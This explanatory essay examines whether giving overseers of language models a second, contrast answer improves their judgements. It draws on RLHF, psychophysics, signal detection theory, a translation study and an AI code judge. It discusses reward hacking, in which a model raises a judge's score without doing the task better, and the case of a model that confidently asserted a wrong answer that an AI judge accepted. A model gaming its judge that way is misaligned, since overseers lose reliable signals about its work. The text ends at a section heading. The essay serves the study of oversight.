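# Does showing an overseer what the model could have said improve oversight?

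## What it means to show an overseer another answer

An overseer is a person or AI model that checks what a language model writes, whether to decide if an answer can be relied on or to train the next version of the model. The overseer can judge an answer by itself or next to a contrast answer, which is a second answer the model could have given to the same question. The contrast answer may expose a mistake that is hard to see in the first answer alone. It may also draw attention to tone and length, or make a wrong answer look acceptable because the other one is worse. Psychologists had to choose between ratings and comparisons long before language models existed, and the choice now affects how developers train and test AI systems.

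A problem from the 1988 AIME, an American mathematics contest for school students, illustrates the difference. During the day, a boss puts letters numbered 1 to 9 on top of a secretary's pile, one at a time and in order. Whenever there is time, the secretary takes the top letter and types it. Leaving for lunch, the secretary mentions that letter 8 is already done. In how many different orders might the secretary type the letters left for the afternoon, counting the case where none are left?

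*Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF* (Kenton, Janzer and colleagues, 2026) includes a solution that a Google DeepMind model wrote during training to a problem about the order in which a secretary types letters. The model reasoned that once letter 8 is typed, the pile can hold any selection of letters 1 to 7. Letter 9 then arrives, and the secretary types everything from the top down. Each selection gives one order, so there are 2⁷ = 128. The model also asserted repeatedly that its logic was clean and its number right. A smaller AI model, acting as judge, saw this solution without another answer to compare it with and accepted it: "Her reasoning is sound, and her calculation is correct."

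The answer is 704. The worked solution in LIVE by Po-Shen Loh's *1988 AIME Problem 15* and the fuller one in Random Math's *problem 15* match the model's treatment of letters 1 to 7 but differ on letter 9. The secretary may have typed letter 9 before lunch, or the boss may bring it at any point in the afternoon, even after some of the older letters are done. If k of the first seven letters remain, letter 9 can go in any of k + 1 places in the order or be absent, giving k + 2 possibilities. Adding these up over every possible set of remaining letters gives 448 + 256 = 704.

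An overseer who sees both solutions knows that at least one is wrong, and knows to check how they treat letter 9, because they match until that point. The overseer can then test them on a small case in which only letter 5 is left at lunch. The first solution allows one order for the afternoon, 9 then 5. The second allows three: 5 alone, 9 then 5, or 5 then 9. The first solution undercounts, because the problem allows the boss to bring letter 9 late.

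The AI judge nearly found this error on its own. When it restated the solution, it put letter 9 last, although the solution puts it first. Both orders are possible, which is why 128 is too low, but the judge missed the mismatch.

Even with two answers, an overseer can miss a good deal. The overseer can't tell from the disagreement alone which answer to believe, and one who couldn't construct the small test would have to choose between a short, confident argument and a longer one with a harder sum. The contrast answer might also have been less useful than 704. A second attempt could have taken the same shortcut to 128, which would have looked like confirmation. Or it could have reached 256 by allowing for letter 9 being finished before lunch but not for its arriving late. An overseer would then be right to prefer 256 to 128, though both are wrong. Leaving out the late arrivals is a shared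 flaw, meaning an error present in both the answer under review and the contrast answer.

### Grading one answer and grading two

In pointwise grading, also called absolute grading, the overseer scores one answer at a time on a fixed scale. In pairwise grading, the overseer sees two answers together and picks the better one, sometimes with a tie allowed. Under a typical pointwise instruction, printed in *When LLM Judge Scores Look Good but Best-of-N Decisions Fail* (2026), an AI judge gives a single whole number from 0 to 100 that reflects helpfulness, accuracy, clarity and completeness. Under the same paper's pairwise instruction, the judge picks the better of two responses and is discouraged from declaring a tie.

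Each format has known weaknesses. *Pairwise or Pointwise?* (Tripathi, Wadhwa and colleagues, 2025) points out that a score given in isolation carries no comparative information, so small differences get lost, and that raters interpret the same scale differently. Pairwise verdicts avoid the scale but can be circular, with A beating B, B beating C and C beating A. They can also depend on which answer came first. *Improving LLM-as-a-Judge Inference with the Judgment Distribution* (Wang, Zhang and Choi, 2025) addresses the order problem by asking the judge once in each order and averaging the results.

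Wang and colleagues also separate how many answers the judge sees from the form of its verdict, a distinction the word "pairwise" tends to obscure. A judge can read two answers together and still give each its own score. It can also score two answers separately and leave someone else to compare the scores, in which case the judging itself involves no comparison. Comparison can also be used only in training. *Counterfactual Pairwise Augmentation Improves Small Pointwise LLM Judges* (2026) describes a judge that trains partly on pairs, on the theory that pairs carry a signal single answers lack, and then judges one answer at a time.

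### How a judgement becomes a training signal

An overseer's mistakes matter more when a model learns from them. The standard way to train a model on human judgments is reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), which *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Lambert, 2025) describes in three steps. First, a developer trains a language model to follow instructions. Next, people compare answers to the same question, and the developer fits a second model, the reward model, to their choices. The reward model takes a question and an answer and returns one number. Finally, the language model writes new answers, the reward model scores them, and an optimiser adjusts the language model to make high-scoring answers more likely. Anthropic still pays people to compare answers, and its *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1 lists "preference selection" among the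 tasks of the workers who help improve its models.

The usual bridge from choices to numbers is the Bradley–Terry model, which treats each choice as a noisy reading of a hidden strength in each answer. If r(A) and r(B) are the scores of two answers, then

P(A preferred to B) = σ(r(A) − r(B)), where σ(z) = 1 / (1 + e^(−z)).

If r(A) = 2 and r(B) = 1, the difference is 1, and the reward model assigns a probability of σ(1), or about 0.73, to a rater choosing A. Fitting the model minimises the negative log of the probability it assigned to the rater's actual choice. This penalty is 0.31 if the rater picks A and 1.31 if the rater picks B, in which case the fit moves the two scores closer together.

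The predicted preference depends only on the difference between the two scores. Scores of 12 and 11 also give 73 per cent, and so do −40 and −41. As Lambert notes, adding the same constant to every score changes no prediction. The formula therefore ranks answers but doesn't separate acceptable ones from unacceptable ones. When a rater correctly prefers 256 to 128 in the letters problem, the reward model learns to score 256 higher, but the comparison gives no information about how far both answers fall short. Yet once training starts, the reward model scores each answer separately, even though it learned from pairs.

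Reinforcement learning from AI feedback (RLAIF) replaces human raters with an AI judge. Lambert traces the term to Constitutional AI, an Anthropic method in which a language model reads a written principle and two answers, then chooses the answer that better fits the principle. Developers can train a reward model on these choices, as they would on human ones, or use the judge's verdict directly as the reward. Kenton and colleagues ask their judge about each solution eight times and use the share of favourable votes as the reward, so six favourable votes give a reward of 0.75.

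A pairwise judge can also supply a direct reward. In *Examining Reasoning LLMs-as-Judges in Non-Verifiable LLM Post-Training* (2026), the model writes a group of answers to one question, and each answer's reward is its average win rate against the others. An answer that beats five of the seven others earns about 0.71. Comparing every pair in a group of eight takes 28 judgments, rather than the eight needed to score each answer separately. The reward also depends on the rest of the group, so the same answer earns more when the others are weaker.

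Lambert's rule of thumb for choosing between human and AI judges is that human preference data has high noise and low bias, while AI preference data has low noise and high bias. Noise tends to average out over many judgements, but bias doesn't, and a model under training can learn to exploit it. This is one cause of reward hacking, where a model raises the judge's score without doing the task better.

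Mathematics is a slightly artificial setting for studying oversight. A program can check whether the answer is 128 or 704, and a developer with such a checker would train on it and not need the judge. Kenton and colleagues acknowledge this, and in their judge-based training they use the known answers only for measurement. Researchers hope that lessons from checkable problems carry over to summaries of long documents or open-ended research, where no answer key exists.

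### What an overseer can have besides the answer

"Another answer" can mean several things, and an overseer may also get help that contains no other answer. The letters problem shows how these cases differ.

| Given besides the solution "128" | What it might contain | What the overseer still has to do |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | – | Find the gap unaided |
| A second sample from the same model | Another attempt: 704, 256, or 128 again | Decide which is right, if either is |
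| A trusted reference answer | 704, known to be correct | Check the solution against it and assign credit |
| A rival answer with an argument for it | 704, plus a case for why letter 9 can arrive late | Weigh an argument from an interested party |
| A critique with no rival answer | "The solution assumes letter 9 arrives before any afternoon typing" | Check whether the objection holds |

The other answers an overseer might see differ mainly in whether the overseer can trust them to be correct. A reference answer can be trusted because it serves as an answer key. *RealMath-Eval* (2026) has a judge score a single student's solution against a reference answer. It classifies this as pointwise grading even though the judge sees two answers, which is reasonable because the judge isn't asked which is better. But success with a trusted key is weak evidence of what a judge can do with a second sample,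 which isn't guaranteed to be correct and may repeat the first one's mistakes.

The word "debate" also covers two arrangements. In some experiments, two AI systems defend different answers to a multiple-choice question, and one of them has to argue for a wrong answer. In the version Kenton and colleagues use, one model writes a solution and a critic, a model that assesses another's answer for the judge, argues against it. The critic need not offer its own answer. If this second arrangement helps a judge, the help comes from the objection, so the result should not count as evidence that seeing alternatives helps. In consultancy, one AI gives the judge additional argument for an answer, and nobody argues against it.

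A critique's usefulness to an overseer depends partly on the critic's instructions. Kenton and colleagues wrote one prompt that tells the critic to confirm a correct solution, and another that forbids it to suggest the solution is correct and tells it to point the judge to the part that most needs checking. A critique that mentions no errors is therefore much weaker evidence of a correct solution under the second prompt.

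### Three ways to say that oversight improved

Preference agreement is the share of cases in which a judge picks the answer that human raters prefer. Wang and colleagues use a common form of it, which gives a judge one point for the raters' choice, half a point for a tie and none for the other answer. On one of their two datasets, they keep only the 1,132 of 1,814 cases in which the raters were unanimous. This makes the target cleaner but excludes the cases where people found the choice hard. The target is still preference, so a judge earns points for picking a fluent wrong answer if raters prefer it.

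Flaw detection measures the judge against known truth. A hit is a flawed answer that the judge flags, and a false alarm is a sound answer that it flags. Both matter, because a judge who flags everything never misses. Suppose 20 of 100 answers are flawed. A judge who approves all 100 is right 80 per cent of the time and catches nothing. Another judge flags 12 of the flawed answers and 8 of the sound ones, for a hit rate of 60 per cent and a false-alarm rate of 10 per cent, yet its accuracy is only 84 per cent. Two summary measures show the gap better:

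- Macro-F1 computes an F1 score (the harmonic mean of precision and recall) for flawed answers and another for sound ones, then averages the two; it rises from 0.44 for the first judge to 0.75 for the second.
- The Matthews correlation coefficient, (TP·TN − FP·FN) / √((TP+FP)(TP+FN)(TN+FP)(TN+FN)), uses all four counts of true and false positives and negatives, and runs from −1 through 0 (no better than chance) to 1; the second judge gets 0.5, and the first gets 0 by convention.

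The last measure is the quality of a model trained on the judgements. It can disagree with the other two because training changes the answers. A judge that favours a confident tone may do well on a test set where few wrong answers sound confident, then do badly once the model has learned to sound confident every time. A judge can also score well on average but choose poorly among several answers to the same question, since its average may come from telling easy questions from hard ones.

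For the 128-and-256 pair, the first two yardsticks give different results for the same verdict. A judge that prefers 256 agrees with any sensible rater, but if it reports only that preference, it has not detected the flaw in either answer.

### Four views

One view is that overseers should compare answers, because a difference between two answers shows where a mistake may be. A second is that they should grade each answer on its own, because comparison makes confidence, length and flattery count for more than they should. A third is that showing another answer isn't enough, and an advocate should also explain why it might be right. A fourth is that overseers should use other answers only as a consistency check, looking harder when the answers disagree but basing the verdict on other evidence. People who hold these views disagree about whether comparison can reveal a flaw that both answers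 share, whether any benefit lasts once a model trains against the judge, and whether people catch more errors when they see both sides.

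## Why comparison may sharpen judgement

The view that overseers should compare answers comes from psychophysics, the study of how people perceive physical quantities such as loudness and weight. Its experimenters have long known that people can reliably tell two tones apart but do badly when they hear one tone and have to place it on a scale. If judging an answer is anything like judging a tone, an overseer should do better with a contrast answer than without one. The argument is partly statistical, because a comparison can cancel errors of judgement that affect both answers alike, and partly psychological, because some qualities of an answer are hard to see without another to compare it with.

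### The limits of judging one thing at a time

In an absolute identification experiment, a participant learns a set of tones (ten, for example) numbered from lowest to highest, then hears them one at a time and gives the number of each. People find this very hard, even when they can easily tell any two of the tones apart. The psychologist George Miller drew attention to this puzzle in 1956, and *Absolute Identification by Relative Judgment* (Stewart, Brown and Chater, 2005) starts from it. The task resembles pointwise grading because both involve giving a single item a number on a fixed scale.

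Researchers measure performance on this task in bits. Perfect identification of two equally likely items is one bit, of four items two bits, and of eight items three. Stewart and colleagues collected the limits that earlier experimenters had found: 1.7 bits for the saltiness of a solution, about 2.2 for the loudness of a tone, and, in two of three studies, 2.3 for its pitch. A limit of 2.3 bits is equivalent to identifying about five pitches perfectly, however many the set contains. Limits are higher for some visual attributes, and people reached 4.5 bits in one study of the angle of a line.

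The limit arises because people can't hold a stable scale in mind, even when they can hear the differences between tones. In one experiment, spacing the tones more widely, over 363 to 652 hertz instead of 420 to 563, made neighbouring tones easier to tell apart but hardly improved identification. In another, participants distinguished the fifth and sixth items of a series almost perfectly when they heard only those two, but confused them when the rest of the series was included.

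The pointwise instruction described earlier asks for a whole number from 0 to 100, which can carry up to 6.7 bits. If an overseer's sense of quality resembled the sense of pitch, most of those 101 values would add no information. The analogy is loose, because a written answer varies in many ways at once and a reader can reason about it, which nobody can do with a tone. It still gives some grounds for doubting that a human grader's 71 on Monday reflects the same quality as a 71 on Thursday.

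Stewart and colleagues' explanation is that people have no lasting memory of absolute magnitudes, so they judge how far the current item lies from the previous one and add that difference to the previous item's number. To test this, they had 19 students identify ten tones and gave false feedback on 5 per cent of trials. After feedback that was one step too high, the next response rose by an average of 0.57 steps. Their theory predicted a full step, and they suggest that some memory of earlier tones explains the shortfall.

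Other psychologists disagree with this account. In 2007 Scott Brown, Anthony Marley and Yves Lacouture objected that it failed to predict a gain in accuracy after large jumps between items. Stewart, in *Absolute Identification Is Relative*, replied that the account does predict the gain when fitted to the trial-by-trial data, but underestimates its size. *Relative judgement is relatively difficult* later reported two experiments as evidence against the idea that people identify each item by comparing it with the previous one. The dispute is about the mechanism. Stewart and colleagues knew of no absolute identification experiment without strong sequence effects, in which responses drift towards the previous item and away from earlier ones.

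For human overseers, those sequence effects may matter more than the limit in bits. A person who grades a hundred answers one at a time may already be comparing each one with the last, which probably answered a different question. A contrast answer would at least replace that comparison with a relevant one. This doesn't apply to an AI judge that scores each answer in a fresh session, because it has no previous answer to drift towards.

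### Thurstone's law

In *A Law of Comparative Judgment* (1927), Louis Thurstone wanted to measure qualities that have no physical unit, such as the excellence of handwriting, the merit of children's drawings or people's opinions on disputed public issues. He began with the fact that people who compare the same two specimens of handwriting on several occasions sometimes change their verdict. Thurstone reasoned that each specimen produces a range of impressions scattered around a typical value, and that the observer picks whichever specimen seems better on that occasion. How often the observer picks one specimen over the other therefore shows how far apart the two typical values are, relative to the scatter.

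In symbols, if S₁ and S₂ are the typical values and σ₁ and σ₂ the standard deviations of the scatter, then

S₁ − S₂ = x₁₂ · √(σ₁² + σ₂² − 2rσ₁σ₂).

Here x₁₂ is the share of verdicts for the first specimen, converted into standard deviations of a normal curve. It is 0 when the specimens win equally often and 1 when the first wins 84 per cent of the time. The Bradley–Terry model uses the same idea with a slightly different curve.

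The term r, the correlation between the two errors in a single comparison, matters most for oversight. Thurstone saw that it could be positive or negative. An observer in a generous mood will see a little too much merit in both specimens, which makes r positive, and the excess cancels when the observer compares them. But an observer who happens to see one specimen as unusually fine may think less of the other because of it. This contrast effect makes r negative, since the observer overrates one specimen and underrates the other.

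Thurstone guessed that contrast would be slight for complicated things such as handwriting and strongest for simple ones such as weights and shades of grey, but he said this still needed an experiment. For practical work, he suggested setting r to zero. He wrote that the law is safe to use with a group of judges, rather than one person, if the group is not divided by "prejudices for or against particular elements of the specimen". An overseer who is partial to confident prose has that kind of prejudice, and averaging judgements does not remove it.

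### How much a second answer should help

Signal detection theory turns this picture into predictions about accuracy. The theory dates from the 1950s, and David Green and John Swets set it out in a 1966 textbook. Landy's *Signal Detection Theory* gives the example of someone looking down a foggy street and deciding whether a person is approaching. The same reasoning applies when an overseer judges answers to a question that has one sound answer and one flawed answer. The overseer's impression of quality is better on average for the sound answer, but it varies from one reading to the next. The gap between the two averages, divided by the standard deviation of that variation, is called d′ ("d prime").

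If d′ = 1, which is a hard case, then about 16 per cent of the time the flawed answer makes a better impression than the sound answer does on average.

An overseer who sees one answer, equally likely to be sound or flawed, has to set a threshold and approve the answer if its apparent quality is above it. The best threshold is halfway between the average apparent quality of sound answers and that of flawed ones. If these averages are d′ standard deviations apart, each is d′/2 from the threshold, and the chance of a correct verdict is Φ(d′/2), where Φ(z) is the share of a standard normal distribution below z. For d′ = 1, this is Φ(0.5), or 69 per cent.

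An overseer who sees both answers needs no bar and can choose whichever seems better. The difference between the two impressions averages d′. Each impression has its own error, so the variance of the difference is 1 + 1 = 2 and its standard deviation is √2. The overseer chooses correctly when the sound answer seems better, which happens with probability Φ(d′/√2). For d′ = 1 this is 76 per cent, and *Developing Bayesian adaptive methods for estimating sensitivity thresholds* gives the same figure for an observer with no leaning towards either position.

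Suppose half the variance in each impression comes from something that shifts both together, such as a generous mood or uncertainty about how much working a solution should show. The correlation ρ between the errors (Thurstone's r) is then 0.5. The shared half cancels in the difference, so the variance of the difference falls from 2 to 2(1 − ρ) = 1. Accuracy becomes Φ(d′/√(2(1 − ρ))) = Φ(1), or 84 per cent.

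| What the overseer does, at d′ = 1 | Chance of being right |
|---|---|
| Sees one answer, with the bar halfway between the averages | 69% |
| Sees one answer, with the bar one standard deviation too high | 62% |
| Passes or fails each of two answers separately, and guesses if the verdicts match | 69% |
| Picks the better of two answers, with independent errors | 76% |
| Picks the better of two answers, with half the error shared (ρ = 0.5) | 84% |
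| Picks the better of two answers, with a contrast effect (ρ = −0.5) | 72% |

Most of the rise from 69 to 76 per cent comes from the overseer having twice as much evidence and knowing that one of the two answers is better, rather than from seeing them together. Someone who scored each answer separately on a fine enough scale, and then compared the scores, would also reach 76 per cent. Landy gives the general result that accuracy in a two-way choice equals the area under the curve that plots hits against false alarms as a yes/no judge's threshold varies. This area is also the chance that a randomly chosen sound answer outscores a randomly chosen flawed one.

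Comparing answers can still be better than scoring them separately, for two reasons. First, separate scores are less useful when they are coarse. Suppose each pass-or-fail verdict is correct with probability p. The overseer gets both verdicts right with probability p². With probability 2p(1 − p) the verdicts match, and the overseer has to guess, which succeeds half the time. The total chance of success is p² + p(1 − p) = p, so at d′ = 1, two pass-or-fail verdicts are no more accurate than one. Second, shared errors cancel only if the overseer judges both answers in the same mood and with the same reading of the question. That is likely when the answers appear together, but unlikely when different people score them or one person scores them a week apart.

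The model rests on four assumptions that an overseer may not meet. The first three are that the errors follow a normal distribution with the same spread for both answers, that the overseer has no preference for the answer on the left or the one that came first, and that reading a second answer doesn't make the impression of the first less accurate. The fourth is that exactly one answer is sound, so the overseer only has to choose the better one. This last assumption fails whenever both answers share a flaw.

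The model also accounts for noise but not bias. A judge's preference for long answers, for instance, cancels out in a comparison only when both answers are equally long. If AI judges are less noisy but more biased than people, as Lambert suggests, the statistical case for comparison is stronger for human overseers than for AI ones.

### Tests of the noise model

For decades psychologists considered a two-way choice less prone to bias than a yes/no question, because an observer who tends to say "yes" can't do so when the only options are "first" and "second". Yeshurun, Carrasco and Maloney (2008) tested this assumption in *Bias and sensitivity in two-interval forced choice procedures*. They re-analysed seventeen experiments from three laboratories, in which observers were given two stimuli in succession and said which contained the signal. They also ran an experiment comparing this task with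 two consecutive yes/no judgements, using the same timing. They found little evidence that the two-way choice is unbiased, or that its structure leaves the observer's sensitivity unchanged. In their own data they also rejected the predicted √2 gain in sensitivity over yes/no judgements.

*Interval bias in 2AFC detection tasks* (2011), another re-analysis of published data, found that accuracy often depended strongly on whether the signal came first or second. It concluded that this effect refutes the standard difference model, in which the observer simply picks the stronger impression.

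Pritchett and Murray (2015), in *Classification images reveal decision variables and strategies in forced choice tasks*, examined the decision rule more directly. Over thousands of trials, they worked out which parts of a noisy image swayed each observer, and used this to estimate how strong an impression each stimulus had made on each trial. They then mapped each observer's choices against these pairs of estimates. In their first experiment, three people said whether a black disk or a white disk had come first, and all three behaved as the difference model predicts. None appeared to judge the stimuli separately and guess when the judgements matched, or to ignore one of the two stimuli.

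In the second experiment, nine people said which of two disks, shown side by side, was brighter. Their choices still depended on the difference between the two impressions, but when both impressions were weak, the difference had to be much larger before people chose reliably. One explanation that fits is that they were unsure where to look, so noise from irrelevant places masked faint signals. An overseer looking for a subtle error somewhere in two long answers may be in a similar position, though judging disks in noise is very different from judging written arguments.

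How these failures change the worked numbers depends on which assumption is wrong. Suppose d′ = 1, errors are independent, and the overseer favours the first answer by half a standard deviation. Accuracy is then 86 per cent when the sound answer comes first and 64 per cent when it comes second. The average is still 75 per cent, so a large order effect can barely show in an overall score. Asking in both orders, as Wang and colleagues do with AI judges, reveals the effect. Divided attention is harder to correct. If having two answers to read makes each impression 41 per cent noisier, accuracy returns to 69 per cent and the whole gain from comparison disappears.

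### Qualities that are hard to judge alone

So far the contrast answer has only helped an overseer judge more precisely something already visible. In *The Evaluability Hypothesis* (1996), the psychologist Christopher Hsee proposed that some attributes have almost no influence until there is an alternative to compare them with. His best-known example involves two second-hand music dictionaries, one with 10,000 entries that looks new and one with 20,000 entries and a torn cover. People who saw only one dictionary offered about $24 if it was the intact one and $20 if it was the larger one. People who saw both offered more for the larger one, about $27 compared with $19.

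Hsee argues that few people know whether 10,000 entries is a lot for a music dictionary, so the number hardly affects the price they offer when they see one dictionary alone. A torn cover does affect it, because anyone can see that it is a defect. When people see both dictionaries together, they can compare the entry counts, and they base their prices mainly on those, which matter more than the cover for using a dictionary.

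Completeness is the obvious counterpart in a model's answer. If a summary of a drug trial omits a side effect, a reader who doesn't know the trial has no reason to suspect the omission, but can easily see it by comparing the summary with one that includes the side effect. The solution to the letters problem that left out letter 9's late arrival had this kind of flaw.

The hypothesis predicts that joint evaluation will give more weight to attributes that are hard to evaluate alone, whether or not they matter, so it isn't always the better guide. With the dictionaries, the attribute that gains weight happens to be the important one. When an overseer compares two answers, that attribute might be length, which is also easier to judge by comparison.

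In *When Performance Trumps Gender Bias* (2016), Iris Bohnet, Alexandra van Geen and Max Bazerman tested whether comparing candidates makes people rely less on an irrelevant attribute, in this case gender. Participants acting as employers chose people to perform a mathematical or a verbal task, and earned more if the person they chose did well. They knew each candidate's gender and result in an earlier round. Some employers saw one candidate, whom they could accept or pass over for someone drawn from the pool, while others saw two candidates together. Employers who saw one candidate relied on stereotypes, favouring men for the mathematical task and women for the verbal one. Those who saw two mostly chose the better past performer, and gender had no detectable influence on their choices.

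On Hsee's account, a single past score is hard to interpret, so the employer falls back on a stereotype, whereas two scores can simply be ranked. This is encouraging for comparison, but the experiment gave employers the relevant attribute as a number. An overseer comparing two essays on monetary policy has no such number and has to work out which is more accurate, while tone and length are easy to see. People who favour comparison and people who favour grading in isolation disagree mainly about whether comparison reduces or increases the influence of tone and length.

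### Translators who saw one translation or two

The most detailed test on the output of language systems comes from translation. In *Enhancing Human Evaluation in Machine Translation with Comparative Judgment* (Song, Riley and colleagues, 2025), professional translators checked machine translations of news articles from Chinese into English and from English into German. Using a standard scheme, they highlighted each error in the text, gave it a category such as accuracy, fluency or style, and rated it major or minor. A major error usually takes five points off a translation's score, and a minor one takes off one.

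The translators worked in three formats. In the first, they marked the errors in one translation at a time. In the second, they saw two translations of the same passage side by side and marked the errors in both. In the third, they saw two translations and said only which was better and by how much. The same three people assessed a given translation in all three formats. Song and colleagues chose five pairs of translation systems for each language direction, with the systems in each pair similar in quality to make the comparisons difficult.

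They measured agreement with Krippendorff's α, which is 0 when raters agree no more than they would by chance and 1 when they agree perfectly. Here it measures how consistently the three translators preferred the same translation or agreed on a tie, not whether they marked the same errors.

| | One at a time, marking errors | Side by side, marking errors | Side by side, choosing only |
|---|---|---|---|
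| Agreement (α), Chinese–English | 0.218 | 0.251 | 0.238 |
| Agreement (α), English–German | 0.235 | 0.359 | 0.240 |
| Ties, Chinese–English | 7% | 17% | 19% |
| Ties, English–German | 7% | 12% | 16% |
| Same error marked in both translations, Chinese–English | 27% | 68% | – |
| Same error marked in both translations, English–German | 45% | 79% | – |

Translators agreed more when they compared translations, but agreement stayed low in every format. For German, translators who only chose the better translation agreed hardly more than those who saw one at a time, so nearly all of the gain depended on marking errors as well as seeing both translations. For Chinese–English, agreement on the longest third of passages was lower side by side (0.171) than one at a time (0.202), and agreement on the least similar pairs of translations didn't change. Two texts are hardest to hold in mind together in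 these cases, so the noise model's assumption about attention is most doubtful there. In German, however, agreement rose even on the longest passages.

The last two rows of the table show the largest effect. Two systems often make the same mistake in the same words. Song and colleagues took the errors that a translator had marked in wording shared by both translations, and measured how often the translator had marked the error in both. For example, a translator might object to "arabica" in one version of a sentence about Brazilian coffee when the other version uses the word in the same place. When translators into English saw one translation at a time, they were consistent in only about a quarter of such cases, so one translation could lose points for an error that went unmarked in the other. When they saw the translations side by side, they were consistent in about two thirds. This greater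 consistency also explains the ties, since uneven marking had caused many of the small differences in the one-at-a-time scores.

Consistency improved even for pairs of translations that the translators never saw together, from 27 to 47 per cent for Chinese–English and from 46 to 64 per cent for English–German. Song and colleagues suggest that side-by-side marking sharpened the translators' standards. But the one-at-a-time marks date from 2023 and the side-by-side marks from 2024, so the translators may have become more consistent because they had more practice or had seen the passages before.

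The carry-over figures help to separate these explanations. In 2023, consistency was almost identical for the pairs that would later appear together and for those that wouldn't. In 2024, it was higher for the pairs shown together, by about 21 percentage points in Chinese–English and 15 in English–German. Practice should have helped both groups, so the difference is a fair estimate of how much seeing two translations at once improves consistency. The rest of the improvement could come from learning, practice or both.

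None of this shows that the marks were right. Song and colleagues had no agreed list of real errors to check them against, so the study measures neither hits nor false alarms. If "arabica" was a good word, a translator who objected to it twice would still count as consistent, unlike one who objected only once.

The types of error that the translators marked give some indirect evidence. When they saw translations side by side, they marked more major accuracy errors in the English translations. Part of the increase was relabelling, since some errors counted as terminology or style in 2023 but as accuracy in 2024. But Song and colleagues also checked 50 passages from the system with the largest increase and found that many of the accuracy errors had no mark at all in the earlier round. They think comparison draws attention to an accuracy error when only one of the translations contains it, as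 Hsee's hypothesis would suggest.

The translators didn't simply mark more of everything, either. Their average number of marks in Chinese–English fell from 2,936 to 2,642, even though the later average includes one person who marked so many errors that Song and colleagues left the data out of their main results. In the German translations, the mix of error types hardly changed. The comparison probably exposed real mistakes in the English translations, but without a reference list of errors, some of the new marks could be false alarms.

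Song and colleagues also have some evidence on contrast effects, because one system, GPT-4, appeared in two of the German pairs. Its normalised error score (lower is better) was −0.29 in one pair and −0.31 in the other, against −0.27 when translators saw it alone, so the pairing made little difference. But this is only one system, and its partners were of similar quality, so the comparison doesn't test what happens beside a very good or very bad translation. The task may also have limited contrast effects, since translators had to mark particular errors before a score was calculated.

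The format hardly mattered for ranking whole systems. All three formats gave the same winner in every Chinese–English pair and in four of the five English–German pairs, and the difference in the remaining pair was too small to be reliable when translators only chose a winner. Averaging over a hundred or more passages removes most of the noise in one-at-a-time marking. An overseer deciding whether to rely on a single answer can't average this way, so the gains on individual passages matter more to them.

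### AI judges that compare code

*CriterAlign* (Li, Cvejić and colleagues, 2026) provides a comparable test with an AI judge. Its main benchmark has 3,785 examples, each with a programming task, two solutions and a human verdict that favours one solution or declares a tie. The judge, an open-weight model called Qwen2.5-VL-32B, tries to predict that verdict. It first writes a list of criteria for the task, known as a rubric. In the pointwise version, it decides whether each solution meets each criterion, and a weighted total determines the winner. In the pairwise version, it picks the solution that better meets each criterion, and a final step weighs up those choices.

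The best pointwise version matched the human verdict 55.0 per cent of the time, and the pairwise version 61.8 per cent. Always choosing the first solution would have matched it 45.0 per cent of the time, so the pointwise rubric was a poor predictor. The different final step doesn't explain the gap, because when Li and colleagues passed the pointwise verdicts to a final judge that compared the solutions, accuracy was 53.3 per cent with one set of prompts and 51.2 per cent with another.

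Some of the gap may come from the pointwise judge's coarse scale, since it could only answer yes or no. If both solutions meet a criterion, two yeses don't show which one meets it better, just as two pass-or-fail verdicts didn't in the noise model. Li and colleagues didn't test a judge that gives each solution a fine-grained score. Most of the pairwise version's success also didn't depend on the rubric, since the same model scored 60.4 per cent when it was shown both solutions without the rubric and asked which one people would prefer.

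Like the human observers in the forced-choice experiments, the judge was sensitive to order. Across all the criteria, it favoured the first solution in 44.4 per cent of verdicts and the second in 31.5 per cent. Li and colleagues repeated each comparison with the order reversed and discarded the verdicts that changed. This removed almost all of the imbalance and raised accuracy by one point. The full system, which added written guidance on what people tend to prefer, reached 66.3 per cent accuracy.

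All of these figures measure preference agreement, and one of the paper's examples shows how much that can differ from detecting flaws. The task was to write a program that displays Rule 30, which turns a row of live and dead cells into the next row. Each cell's next state depends on its current state and those of its two neighbours, so Rule 30 specifies an outcome for each of eight possible patterns. The first solution gets three of the eight wrong. Starting from one live cell, it prints a single diagonal line instead of the spreading, irregular triangle that Rule 30 produces. The second solution gets all eight right.

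The plain judge preferred the first solution because it was simpler and used no colour. The full system preferred the second, citing its coloured output, its treatment of cells at the edges and its stable layout. Both saw the two programs, which differ in three places in the lines that define the rule. Li and colleagues report no reason for either verdict that mentions these differences. If the human voter also chose the second program, the benchmark counts the full system's verdict as correct, although the reported reasons don't include the error that makes the first program useless.

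## Why answers may be better judged one at a time

The case for pointwise grading starts from verdicts like those on the Rule 30 programs, where the AI judge's reported reasons were mostly about colour and layout. A comparison draws attention to whatever differs between two answers, and style often differs more visibly than substance. Two competent answers to the same question have to report much the same facts, but they can differ in length and in how confident they sound. An overseer who sees only one answer has to ask whether it meets the standard, instead of settling for the easier question of how two answers differ.

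A judge that favors confident prose will do so whether it sees one answer or several. The argument for judging answers one at a time therefore works only if the judge gives style more weight when it sees two answers than when it sees one.

### Adding a bias to the noise model

In the noise model, the overseer picks whichever answer makes the better impression. Suppose the flawed answer is worse by d′ = 1, as before, but its confident tone is worth b = 1.5 to the overseer. The sound answer's average lead is then d′ − b = −0.5, and the chance of a correct choice is

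Φ((d′ − b) / √(2(1 − ρ))).

If the errors are independent, the overseer is right with probability Φ(−0.35), or 36 per cent. If half the error is shared (ρ = 0.5), the probability falls to Φ(−0.5), or 31 per cent. Without the bias, the same two cases gave 76 and 84 per cent. The main statistical argument for showing answers side by side was that it cancels shared noise, but here cancelling that noise makes the overseer wrong more often. The same happens whenever b is larger than d′.

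Tone doesn't always favour the flawed answer. If it favours the sound answer half the time, the overseer gets 96 per cent of those cases right with independent errors and 99 per cent with shared ones, which brings the overall averages to 66 and 65 per cent. The overseer would look mediocre on such a test set, although it is excellent on half the cases and worse than a coin toss on the other half.

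As before, scoring the two answers separately on a fine scale is as accurate as comparing them when the errors are independent, so separate scoring helps only if it reduces b. If tone is worth 0.5 to an overseer who sees one answer at a time, accuracy is Φ(0.35), or 64 per cent, up from 31 per cent in the biased comparison.

### Rewriting the losing answer

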